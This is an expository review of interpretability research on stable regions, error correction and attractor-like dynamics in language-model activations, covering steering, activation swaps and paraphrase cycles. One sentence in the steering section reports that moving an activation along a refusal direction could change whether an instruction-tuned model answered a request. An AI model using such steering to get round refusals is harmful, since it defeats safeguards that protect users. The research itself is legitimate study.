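Corrections develop during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern after 5 per cent of its training, but by 21 per cent corrections had begun to appear in its middle layers, and they later strengthened and spread. MLPs do most of the correcting, since their outputs oppose those of both the preceding MLP and the preceding attention block. Attention blocks also oppose earlier MLPs but tend to reinforce one another.

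Patrawala and colleagues considered whether normalisation causes the effect. A block that receives only a normalised copy of the residual stream has no information about the original's size, so it might add too much, and the next layer would then remove the excess. However, the effect remained strong in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise block outputs before adding them to the residual stream. The selective pattern of eigenvalues also does not look like a simple reduction in size.

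They propose instead that one layer produces several candidate features and the next uses context to remove the wrong ones. At the end of "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next keep only "million". They did not test this directly. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2025) also describes the suppression of irrelevant features, but as a final stage of processing, whereas these corrections are most common earlier in the model.

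These corrections cannot explain activation plateaus in general, because GPT-2 has plateaus but showed no systematic corrections between neighbouring layers. MLPs account for most of both the plateaus and the corrections, but nobody appears to have measured the two together in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B. Doing so could show whether the layers that correct most also flatten the plateaus most.

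## The shape of stable regions in activation space

The plateaus in the previous section are flat stretches along single lines through activation space. They are cross-sections of stable regions, which are sets of activations that lead to nearly the same output. Narrow bands separate these regions, and a small step across a band can change the output a lot. Experiments on open models with up to nine billion parameters show roughly where the regions lie, but researchers have not settled why they exist.

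### Regions larger than the linear pieces

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. As in the GPT-2 Large experiments, they mixed the last token's activations from two prompts, this time along a straight line and just after the first layer. They then measured how far this moved the activation after the last layer from its undisturbed value.

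In Qwen2-0.5B, two prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in" gave a curve that was flat, jumped sharply and then flattened again. Two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave an almost straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the "street" prompts lie in different regions and the "cloud" prompts lie in the same one.

A straight line is weak evidence of a shared region, because any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. In a larger comparison in Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues scaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so that a straight line has a slope of 1. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. One of the low-slope pairs was "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which share little except their last word. After a single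 layer, the activation probably still depends mostly on the token, so these results link the regions to the last token more clearly than to meaning.

Training produces the regions. Janiak and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated excerpts from English books through each model. The median curve was close to straight with random initial weights and became steeper during training. OLMo-1B stopped sharpening earlier than OLMo-7B, and larger models had steeper curves in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families. Plateaus sharpen from layer to layer, so depth may explain part of the difference between OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, and OLMo-7B, which has 32. The two larger Qwen2 models both have 28 layers, so depth cannot explain any difference between them.

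A steeper median curve could mean that boundaries became sharper or that the model had more of them. To look at the boundaries directly, Janiak and colleagues took two-dimensional slices through three activations in OLMo-7B and coloured each point according to which of the three activations' outputs it produced. During training, the slices changed from smooth gradients to patches of solid colour with sharp edges. In a few slices, existing regions may also have split.

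Stable regions are much larger than the pieces of activation space on which a network is linear. Each piece is defined by which units are positive, as in the piecewise-linear recurrent networks described earlier, though Qwen2's units are smooth, so its pieces are only roughly linear. Between the ends of a typical path in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign while the output usually jumped only once, so the path must have crossed many pieces within each stable region. Janiak and colleagues consider this indirect evidence of size because they counted crossings along lines and did not estimate the volume or number of regions. They saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

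### Real and synthetic activations

A vector can closely resemble a real activation without lying in the middle of a stable region. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* showed this by replacing the sparse autoencoder features in real GPT-2 small activations with other features. In the most careful version, the new features had the same strengths as the old ones, were active about as often in ordinary text, and formed similar angles with the strongest feature.

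These synthetic activations behaved almost like real ones when used as targets. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* moved real activations toward each kind of target in steps of length 0.5 and recorded where the final-layer distance rose most steeply. On average, this was at step 41 for real targets, 43 for synthetic ones, and 52 for random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. The synthetic activations resembled real ones much less when used as starting points. The final-layer distance crossed a fixed threshold earlier than it did from real activations, and about as early as from random vectors. Their plateaus were weaker than real ones, though not entirely absent.

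These experiments used ordinary distance, so the flat start of the KL divergence cannot explain the difference between real and synthetic starting points.

### Sending a circle through the layers

To map the surroundings of an activation in more detail, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used circles instead of straight lines:

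1. Take an activation x with norm r, and choose a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it.
2. Form the circle r(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ), where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The angle θ = 0 gives x itself, and 180° gives its opposite.
3. Pass points on the circle through a block of one or more layers. The outputs form a closed curve.
4. Divide the norm of each output by r to get the norm growth at that angle.
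5. Measure the speed, which is how fast the output moves as θ changes. A high speed means that the block spreads neighbouring points apart, and a low speed means that it keeps them close together.

Adding another direction turns the circle into a sphere, and the change in area replaces speed. Every point on the circle or sphere has the same norm, which avoids the false plateaus that normalisation can create around very long vectors. These plateaus were a problem when Finlayson and colleagues tried straight lines.

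Norm growth and speed measure different things. Suppose a block maps a circle of radius 10 to one of radius 12, and moves the point at angle θ to θ − 0.4 sin 2θ, in radians. The norm growth is 1.2 everywhere, but the speed is 12(1 − 0.8 cos 2θ), which is 2.4 at θ = 0 and 21.6 at θ = 90°. The speed on the original circle is 10, so the block shrinks distances near x to about a quarter of their original size and more than doubles them at right angles to x.

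Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. In some experiments, they removed all the preceding text except the beginning-of-text marker, so that attention could not restore a disturbed activation from its context. They compared real activations with three kinds of synthetic vector:

- **Norm-matched** vectors had random directions and realistic lengths.
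- **Shuffled** vectors took each coordinate from a different real activation.
- **Gaussian** vectors came from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

#### Norm growth around an activation

At most layers, real activations lay in a zone where norms grew modestly, with much higher growth further round the circle. Shuffled and Gaussian vectors lay in a similar zone, but at many layers their norms shrank while those of real activations grew. A layer can shrink a vector's norm only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which would rarely happen by chance in thousands of dimensions.

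A simple threshold on norm growth could therefore separate real activations from synthetic ones. At each model's best layer, the AUROC for real against Gaussian vectors was between 0.965 and 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. These maxima slightly overstate the method's performance, since other layers did worse and some near the end of the models were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.555 at layer 31 of Llama and 0.478 at layer 36 of Qwen.

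Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic vectors at one layer and tracked them through later layers, where the vectors' norm growth gradually approached that of real activations. They interpret this as error correction, but the same trend could appear simply because the later layers' outputs dilute the inserted vectors. Measuring the distance between the synthetic vectors and real activations at each layer would show whether the synthetic vectors end up among the real ones.

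#### The barrier between two activations

The speed distinguished real from synthetic vectors when the circle contained two activations and its points were run through several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama, but not across a single layer. Between two real activations, the speed usually rose to a peak, which Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier. Pairs of synthetic vectors tended to share a single low-speed stretch.

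The height of this barrier separated real from synthetic pairs well in a fresh sample of 128 pairs:

| AUROC | Norm growth, best layer, Gaussian | Barrier, Gaussian | Barrier, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

Maps of spheres through three real activations in OLMo show how much a block of middle layers stretches the space. Three regions with little stretching are packed together in one hemisphere, with bands of strong stretching between them. This fits the patches that Janiak and colleagues found, although their maps show which output each point leads to instead of the amount of stretching.

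### Why a low-expansion region is not a basin of attraction

Finlayson and colleagues call these regions "attracting basins", though they are not basins in the strict sense because a block of four layers ends before its states can settle.

Low speed does not guarantee contraction, because it is low only relative to the rest of the circle. If the block in the example above produced a circle of radius 60 instead of 12, the speed would be 12 near x and 108 at right angles to it. The speed would still dip deeply at x, but distances around x would grow by a fifth. Showing contraction requires the absolute stretching factor in every direction, not only along the circle.

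A barrier does not always separate two basins. In a system with two attractors, nearby states on opposite sides of the basin boundary move apart, so the boundary appears as a ridge of strong stretching. But a system with a single attractor can also have such a ridge. For example, the rule 10 + tanh(5x) sends −1 to about 9 and 1 to about 11, and it stretches distances strongly around 0. Measuring one step would show two low-expansion regions with a sharp barrier between them, but applying the rule again sends both states to 11, where they stay.

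The measurements establish that several middle layers expand the area around a real activation less than they expand the space between two real activations. The term "low-expansion region" describes this area without implying that it contains an attractor.

### Steering from one region to another

If these regions affect the output, moving an activation from one to another should change what the model writes. Finlayson and colleagues found that moving a single activation along a direction associated with refusal could change whether Llama 3 8B Instruct answered a request. They tested this more thoroughly by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese.

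Finlayson and colleagues averaged the layer-16 activations for English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia text and used the differences between these averages as steering vectors between the languages. On spheres spanned by these vectors, activations from each language fell into a separate low-expansion region. The English region was the largest, which they take as a hint that English has a special place in the model. Along the English-to-Chinese direction, the model's most probable next token generally switched from English to Chinese between low-speed regions.

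The usual way to steer is to add the same vector to every activation. If the regions matter, this should fail when the vector is too short to reach the Chinese region or long enough to overshoot it. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed at the point of lowest speed on the Chinese side. They did not steer if the only other low-speed region lay in the opposite direction, which often meant the output was already Chinese. The table gives the percentages of most probable next tokens that were Chinese and that belonged to another language. The rest were neutral, such as punctuation.

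| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text | Other language, Wikipedia | Other language, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2 | 58.6 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Tuned, the same for every token | 68.1 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Best for each token, judged by the output | 79.1 | 82.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Each test used 10,000 tokens of English text, and tuned steering used a strength chosen on a separate set of Wikipedia tokens. Switching from tuned to adaptive steering raised the total probability of Chinese tokens from 69.5 to 70.7 per cent on Wikipedia and from 77.6 to 79.5 per cent on web text. It lowered the probability of tokens in other languages from 13.8 to 12.8 per cent on Wikipedia and from 10.4 to 9.2 per cent on web text.

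Adaptive steering's improvement over tuned steering is statistically significant but small. Finlayson and colleagues report a 19 per cent reduction in non-Chinese tokens on web text, from 8.2 to 6.6, and a reduction of about 6 per cent on Wikipedia. Adaptive steering closed about a third of the gap between tuned steering and the best possible result on web text, and about a tenth on Wikipedia.

The result supports the view that the low-speed regions carry information about the output, since the method picks a strength without using any output. But any method that adapts to each activation, such as one that always turns it by the same angle, might beat a fixed strength. Comparing adaptive steering with such a method would strengthen the evidence by showing how much of the gain comes from the regions.

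### Interference and error correction

One proposed explanation for stable regions starts from superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, illustrates this with three features in a plane, whose directions are 120° apart. The dot product of the state with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. Applying a ReLU to each reading sets the negative ones to zero, which recovers all three values exactly. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the state is the same as if none were active.

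The false readings of −0.5 are called interference. No arrangement of the directions can remove it, because for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in a plane the minimum is 1.5, and the 120° arrangement reaches it. Superposition is workable because few features are active at once.

Interference becomes a bigger problem when a network computes with overlapping features through many layers. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks whose features are either on or off and whose layers compute combinations such as "A and B". Errors carry from one layer into the next and can grow exponentially. If every layer tripled them, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, almost the difference between on and off.

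Hänni and colleagues solved this by inserting an error-correcting layer after each layer of computation. If the correction reduced the error tenfold, an error that grew from 0.01 to 0.03 during computation would then shrink to 0.003. They proved that a network of width d with such layers can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the circuit is very deep.

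An error-correcting layer has to suppress small readings and keep large ones, so it should affect some directions more than others. The rule 3x² − 2x³ from earlier sections can model this if applied separately to the strength of each feature. For simplicity, the features here are perpendicular and initially inactive. A disturbance of length 0.6 along one feature raises that feature to 0.6, and the rule turns this into 0.648. A disturbance of the same length spread evenly over 36 features raises each to 0.1, and the rule reduces each to 0.028, so the whole disturbance shrinks to 0.168. Such a network would tolerate generic noise and still respond when a single feature changes.

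The proof shows that error correction is sufficient for computing in superposition in this design, but not that every network that computes this way must have it, or that trained language models work like this. The theory covers very wide networks with on-or-off features, few of which are active at once. Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 small as "weak evidence" of error correction.

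### Comparing features with mixtures of features

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether models correct errors feature by feature. If they do, a model should be more sensitive to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change split between two.

They rotated the last token's activation at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping its norm constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved from its undisturbed value, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest distance that both directions could produce on their own.

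Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions separately. A mixture with mixing angle φ combines cos φ of one direction with sin φ of the other, after an adjustment that makes them perpendicular. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model its plateau-breaking angle α as

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

They fit the exponent p. In suitable coordinates, the equation describes a circle when p = 2 and, for larger p, a superellipse, which bulges toward the corners of a square.

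Suppose each direction breaks the plateau at 30° on its own. In an equal mixture φ is 45°, so both terms are the same and the equation reduces to sin α = 0.5 × 2^(1/2 − 1/p):

| p | Plateau-breaking angle of the equal mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° |
| 2.4 | 32.0° |
| 3 | 34.1° |
| no limit | 45.0° |

With p = 2, the mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone, so only the size of the disturbance matters. With p = 2.4, the angle is two degrees larger, which makes the disturbance's sideways component about 6 per cent longer. The fits are good enough to detect this small effect. For a wealth direction and a gender direction in Gemma-2-9B, the fit gave p = 2.40, and the measured points lay on average 1.2 per cent from the curve.

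#### Results by type of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of direction that might be features, along with three controls. Contrastive directions are differences between average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, without using labelled prompts. The sparse autoencoder directions were those most often active in a sample of web text. For one control, they averaged the differences between 30 randomly paired activations. These random-difference directions share the statistics of real activations but don't represent a concept.

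| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

These figures come from Gemma-2-9B. The evidence is weakest for MELBO, whose interval nearly reaches 2 and overlaps those of all the controls. For contrastive directions, the result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Across these models and many changes to the method, including different layers, thresholds and output measures, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

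They also checked the method on a small artificial network that removes noise from inputs with 4 to 16 times as many features as the network has neurons. They measured p for its true features, which are known, and found values from 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6. The values near 2.3 in language models could therefore come from imperfect guesses at features with a higher p. The artificial network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so these results are better evidence for the method than for any particular value of p.

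#### What the exponent can and cannot show

If a model had more features than dimensions, an exponent of 2 would not allow it to favour all of them. For the three directions in a plane, the squares of a disturbance's components along them add up to 1.5 for every disturbance of length 1, whether it points along a feature or between two. An exponent above 2 can avoid this problem in principle, but how high it must be depends on how the directions are arranged. Any exponent above 2 is enough for perpendicular directions, but for three directions packed this tightly it would have to exceed 4.

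An exponent slightly above 2 can also have a simpler cause. The model in the equation assumes that two directions affect later layers independently. If the layers were instead perfectly linear but turned the two directions into partly opposing changes, those changes would cancel a little in a mixture, and the plateau would extend further. A cosine similarity of −0.11 between the changes would be enough to make an equal mixture look like p = 2.4. Reversing one direction would make the changes reinforce each other and push p below 2, so repeating the measurements with both signs would distinguish this effect from error correction.

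In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that a p above 2 appears to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

### Rival explanations of plateaus

According to a forum reply to Heimersheim and Mendel's original results, any accurate model should have plateaus, for reasons that don't depend on superposition. For example, when the same exam question follows different sets of worked examples, the activations differ slightly but the right answer stays the same, so a model that answers correctly must tolerate such differences. Training doesn't require the same tolerance around vectors that no text produces. Also, in a space with many dimensions, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the few directions the model reads, so it has little effect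 on them.

This accounts for the difference between real and random starting points at least as well as the theory of Hänni and colleagues does. In the discussion that followed, the experimenters accepted that plateaus do not show whether a model uses superposition. But they pointed out that the need for a stable answer does not explain how the layers keep it stable. Some mechanism must reduce the effect of the disturbance, and one could call it error correction whatever its purpose. They had also found that the difference between real and random activations disappeared when they disturbed the 12th layer of GPT-2 small instead of the 2nd. This suggests that the difference arises in the layers between, not in the final conversion to probabilities.

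The exponent is harder to explain by learned robustness of this general kind, which gives no obvious reason why a model would tolerate a mixture of "poor" and "female" better than either alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may reflect robustness unrelated to error correction, but argue that their finding would still show that the model treats some directions differently from others.

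They also consider the possibility that real activations lie on or near a curved, lower-dimensional surface (a data manifold), and that later layers return slightly disturbed activations to it. This would explain why synthetic activations have weaker plateaus, since a vector can have the right mean and covariance, or a plausible set of features, and still lie off the surface. On this view, a small disturbance fades if it points away from the surface, but not if it points along it. Because the surface curves, these directions would change from one activation to another and need not correspond to features that stay the same throughout the space.

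The superposition account does not easily explain the results for synthetic activations. Hänni and colleagues designed networks that correct errors around almost any small set of active features, including sets that never occur together in text. If GPT-2 small worked the same way and sparse autoencoders found its true features, activations built from those features should have strong plateaus, but they did not. Either the autoencoder's features are not the ones the model uses, or the model's tolerance of errors depends on which features normally occur together.

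The explanations are compatible, since a model could correct individual features but do so reliably only near the activations that occurred in training. Measuring p around synthetic activations would help distinguish them. If p stayed above 2 there, even with weaker plateaus, the preference for single features would not depend on being near real data.

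## Perturbing a model while it generates text

During generation, the program adds one token to the context after each pass through the layers. A perturbation may leave the text unchanged, but if it changes even one token, the rest of the answer can change too.

Picking a token can hide the effect of a small disturbance or amplify it. Suppose the two best candidates for the next token have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and the program always picks the higher one. A disturbance that raises the second score by 0.05 doesn't change the text, but one that raises it by 0.15 changes the token, and every later prediction then starts from a different context.

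### Divergence without sampling

Greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token, removes chance from generation. Jaca and colleagues used it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model trained to reason step by step. They added tiny random vectors to the prompt's embeddings and took as their trajectory the sequence of last-layer activations at each generated token. Because a single activation leaves out the rest of the context, and so most of the state, they compared stretches of 16 successive activations.

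In about 90 per cent of the pairs, the disturbed and undisturbed runs began with the same tokens. The disturbance was still present in the activations while the tokens matched, but the distance between the runs sometimes shrank. Then the runs produced different tokens, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off.

A positive Lyapunov exponent describes steady exponential growth, but here the distance grows in jumps. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves, but most fitted poorly, and they conclude that the jumps prevent a reliable estimate of the largest exponent. A fit can also mislead because the growth rate can mostly reflect when the first different token appeared. If the distance stays at 0.001 and then jumps to 0.4 at the 50th token, the average growth rate is about 0.12 per token, but if the same jump comes at the 10th token, the rate is 0.6.

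Jaca and colleagues therefore also measured the number of tokens before two runs first differ. Varying the size of the disturbance could show whether it grows exponentially before that point. With a growth rate of 0.1 per token, a disturbance ten times smaller would need about 23 more tokens to reach the same size. If the disturbance did not grow at all, the runs would still differ once two candidate tokens were so nearly tied that the disturbance changed which one was chosen. Such ties would be about ten times rarer for the smaller disturbance, so the first difference would come about ten times later. The main experiments used disturbances of length 0.00025 to 0.0005, a range too narrow to tell these cases apart.

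Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so sampling noise cannot explain the divergence. The disturbances were close to the limit set by 16-bit rounding, so rounding may have changed their size and direction, but the undisturbed run would still repeat exactly. The experiment therefore shows that a tiny change can lead to a very different text, but not that the runs separate exponentially.

#### When the disturbance drops out of the context

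The disturbed prompt normally stays in the context, so attention can read it again at every step. To test how much this matters, Jaca and colleagues limited attention to the most recent w tokens:

- With w = 1, each position attended only to itself and the runs never diverged.
- With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately.
- With intermediate windows, the first tokens were the same in both runs. These tokens then filled the window, the disturbed prompt dropped out of it, and the runs never diverged.
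- With large windows, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs diverged after a delay.

The intermediate case is a genuine recovery, because the runs no longer differ in anything that later steps use. Each layer can carry information across one window, so the last trace of the disturbance may take up to about 28 windows of identical text to disappear. This recovery depends on the identical tokens and the limit on attention, and can happen even if the layers don't shrink the disturbance.

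#### Recurrence and dimension

Jaca and colleagues also looked for geometric signs of chaos within single runs, using recurrence plots, which mark every pair of steps at which the trajectory is in nearly the same place. They set the distance threshold so that a fixed 3 or 5 per cent of pairs counted as close. At the first layer, most marks were isolated points. At deeper layers, many formed short diagonal lines, which appear when two stretches of a trajectory stay close for a while and then separate, as they do in chaotic systems.

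Text can produce such lines for more ordinary reasons. A model that repeats a phrase or format will pass through similar activations each time, and Jaca and colleagues traced some striped patterns to lists and repeated templates. Recording the same model while it reads text written by people would show how much of the pattern comes from language itself, since the model's output would not affect the trajectory.

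Their estimates of correlation dimension, which measures how the number of close pairs grows with distance, gave a similar contrast. First-layer trajectories resembled random vectors, while last-layer ones appeared to occupy far fewer dimensions than the model's 1,536. The value depended on the choice of distance, so Jaca and colleagues treat it as a sign of structure and not as the dimension of an attractor. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted the pattern at the last layer. (Temperature controls how often the program picks less probable tokens.)

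### Why the control needs a different random seed

When a model samples tokens, two undisturbed runs can diverge from each other almost as often as a disturbed run diverges from an undisturbed one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.52 and another 0.48, and a disturbance swaps these values. If the disturbed and undisturbed runs use independent random numbers, they pick different tokens 50.1 per cent of the time. Two undisturbed runs would differ 49.9 per cent of the time, so the 50.1 per cent figure is not evidence of a strong effect.

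The experiment therefore needs pairs of undisturbed runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence. How often these pairs disagree is the baseline, and only disagreement above it is evidence that the disturbance had an effect.

Using the same random numbers in both runs makes the test more sensitive at first. In the example, the disturbed and undisturbed runs would then differ only 4 per cent of the time, entirely because of the disturbance. But once the texts differ, the same random number can select unrelated words in the two runs. For outcomes at the end of a long answer, the baseline must therefore still come from the differences between undisturbed runs with different seeds.

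### Swapping activations between right and wrong answers

Sampling can also be useful because it can produce a right and a wrong answer from the same prompt. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used such pairs to study hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. He gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 61 prompts and sampled 20 completions of each at temperature 0.7. A program classified each completion as correct, hallucinated or neither by searching it for certain words.

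For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinations. For example, the model sometimes continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with Naypyidaw, the correct answer, and sometimes with Yangon. It gave both kinds of answer to 13 of the 14 prompts that contained a false premise, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe.

Akarlar averaged the predictions of the correct runs and the hallucinated runs separately, then measured the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was zero before the first new token, since the prompts were identical. In 23 of the 25 prompts he analysed, it exceeded 0.5 at the next step. He interprets this as an early commitment to a right or wrong answer.

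By that step, however, the runs have often produced different text. A model that has just written "Yangon" should make different predictions from one that has written "Naypyidaw", whether or not it has attractors. Two runs that gave correct answers in different words would diverge too, so measuring the divergence among correct runs would show how much of the effect has to do with truth. Akarlar acknowledges that his method measures the consequences of the first different token, not the cause of the split.

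#### Success in each direction

Akarlar tested cause and effect by replacing the activation at the last position of one run with the activation from another run of the same prompt. He did this at one layer, just after the first new token, and let the model continue generating text. Each result comes from 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

Replacing an activation in a correct run with one from a hallucinated run made the answer wrong in 87.5 per cent of trials at layer 20, the most effective layer. The reverse swap worked best at layer 24, where it corrected a wrong answer in 33.3 per cent of trials. When Akarlar sampled the same prompts again without swapping activations, 10.4 per cent of answers were correct. Activations from a correct run of a different prompt, or from another hallucinated run of the same prompt, corrected the answer in 12.5 per cent of trials.

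These peaks are the highest of 28 noisy estimates. The average over all layers was 68.5 per cent for making an answer wrong and 16.0 per cent for correcting one, so correction was only slightly more common than in the controls. The standard deviations between layers were 9.1 and 6.5 percentage points. With 24 trials per layer, chance alone would produce about 9.5 and 7.5, so there is no reason to think that any layer differs from the others. The peak correction rate of 33.3 per cent differs from the 10.4 per cent baseline with a p-value of 0.025, but this is not corrected for selecting the best of 28 layers, and Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory.

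He also repeated the swap at layer 20 in three separate series of trials, with quite different results:

| Series of trials at layer 20 | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Correct answers made wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the layer | 20.8 | 87.5 |
| Varying the step | 29.2 at step 1 | 58 to 67, depending on the step |
| Varying the number of successive steps | 12.5 for one step | 58.3 for one step |

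In the last series, swapping activations at four successive steps raised the correction rate from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent. Akarlar concludes that correction requires a sustained intervention. But in an earlier series, the correction rate was 29.2 per cent with a swap at a single step, so the difference could be mostly noise.

#### Unequal basins or easier damage

Akarlar infers that hallucinations lie in a deep basin of attraction, which is easy to enter and hard to leave, and that correct answers lie in a shallower one. On this view, a single swap usually pushes a correct run into the hallucination basin, while later layers and steps absorb a push in the other direction.

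A simpler explanation is that an answer is easier to damage than to repair. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if ten particular tokens are all acceptable. One bad token makes it wrong, but an answer with five bad tokens needs five repairs. A system with no basins would then show the same asymmetry, and repairs would also work better over several steps.

Akarlar's controls cannot exclude this, because he put unrelated activations only into hallucinated runs. They would also need to be put into correct runs. If they caused wrong answers there as often as activations from hallucinated runs did, the content of the hallucinated runs' activations would not matter. Some existing results suggest more than random damage, since the altered runs mostly gave one of the expected wrong answers rather than an answer that was neither correct nor expected. But the model usually gave the expected wrong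 answer without any swap, too.

The result may show only that wrong answers are more common than correct ones for the eight prompts. About 10 per cent of undisturbed answers were correct, so up to 90 per cent were hallucinated. If a swap did nothing except make the model answer afresh, it would correct about 10 per cent of wrong answers and spoil up to 90 per cent of correct ones. That asymmetry is even larger than the one between the averages of 16.0 and 68.5 per cent.

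A fairer test would use prompts for which correct and hallucinated completions are about equally likely, such as the one about the Amazon, which produced ten of each. An experimenter could replace an activation from a correct run with a mixture of that activation and one from a hallucinated run, find the smallest share of the hallucinated one that changes the answer, and then do the same in reverse. If one direction consistently needed a larger share, and unrelated activations of the same size had less effect, unequal basins would become a more plausible explanation.

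Akarlar also tried to predict each prompt's hallucination rate from the activations before generation began. The correlation between predicted and actual rates reached 0.776 at layer 15, which he takes as evidence that the prompt selects a set of basins. But this correlation mainly reflected differences between categories of prompt. Within the three categories large enough to test, the correlations were −0.20, −0.05 and 0.45, and none was statistically significant.

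In preliminary experiments, Akarlar removed a direction associated with hallucination from the residual stream, and the direction returned within two or three steps. This could be recovery toward an attractor. The model could also be recomputing the direction from the prompt and any wrong words it has already written, since these remain in the context. In that case, the direction could return even if the model's layers do not correct the disturbance.

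### Two-step cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase a text repeatedly in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, the experiment that Chytas and Singh cite. They tested eight models, from Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o. In each of 15 rounds, the model produced ten paraphrases of the current text, and the most probable one became the next input.

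They compared texts by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, scaled between 0 and 1. Their periodicity score is one minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart. For English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.72 for Llama 3 8B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score alone does not establish a cycle. The evidence for alternation comes from a comparison of all pairs of rounds, in which texts from even rounds resembled one another, as did texts from odd rounds. The cycles were approximate, since a score of 0.86 means that texts two rounds apart still differed by 14 per cent on average. That average includes the early rounds, before the loop had settled.

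A preference for certain wordings is enough to produce such a cycle. Suppose a model ranks paraphrase A above B and B above C, and always outputs the highest-ranked one that differs from the input. From any starting text, it ends up alternating between A and B. If the output must also differ from the text before the input, the model cycles through A, B and C instead. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the cycle lengthened to three steps when they gave the model the previous paraphrase as well as the current one.

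#### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues disturbed the loop in several ways. Switching at random between four prompts, or alternating between four models, did not remove the two-step pattern. Higher temperatures made successive texts differ more, but the pattern persisted until the output became nonsense. Prompting for more varied grammar and vocabulary lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67.

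They also edited 5 per cent of the text at the end of every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the periodicity score from 0.77 to 0.73, inserting or deleting words at random lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. The edits themselves cause part of each drop, because they make the texts differ even if they don't affect the model's output.

These results show that a two-step rhythm persists under repeated disturbance. The score compares only rounds that are two apart, so it doesn't measure whether the loop returns to the same two texts. A loop that switched from alternating between A and B to alternating between C and D would still score highly. Testing for an attractor would require editing the text once, then comparing later rounds with those of an unedited loop and with those of unedited loops that used other random seeds.

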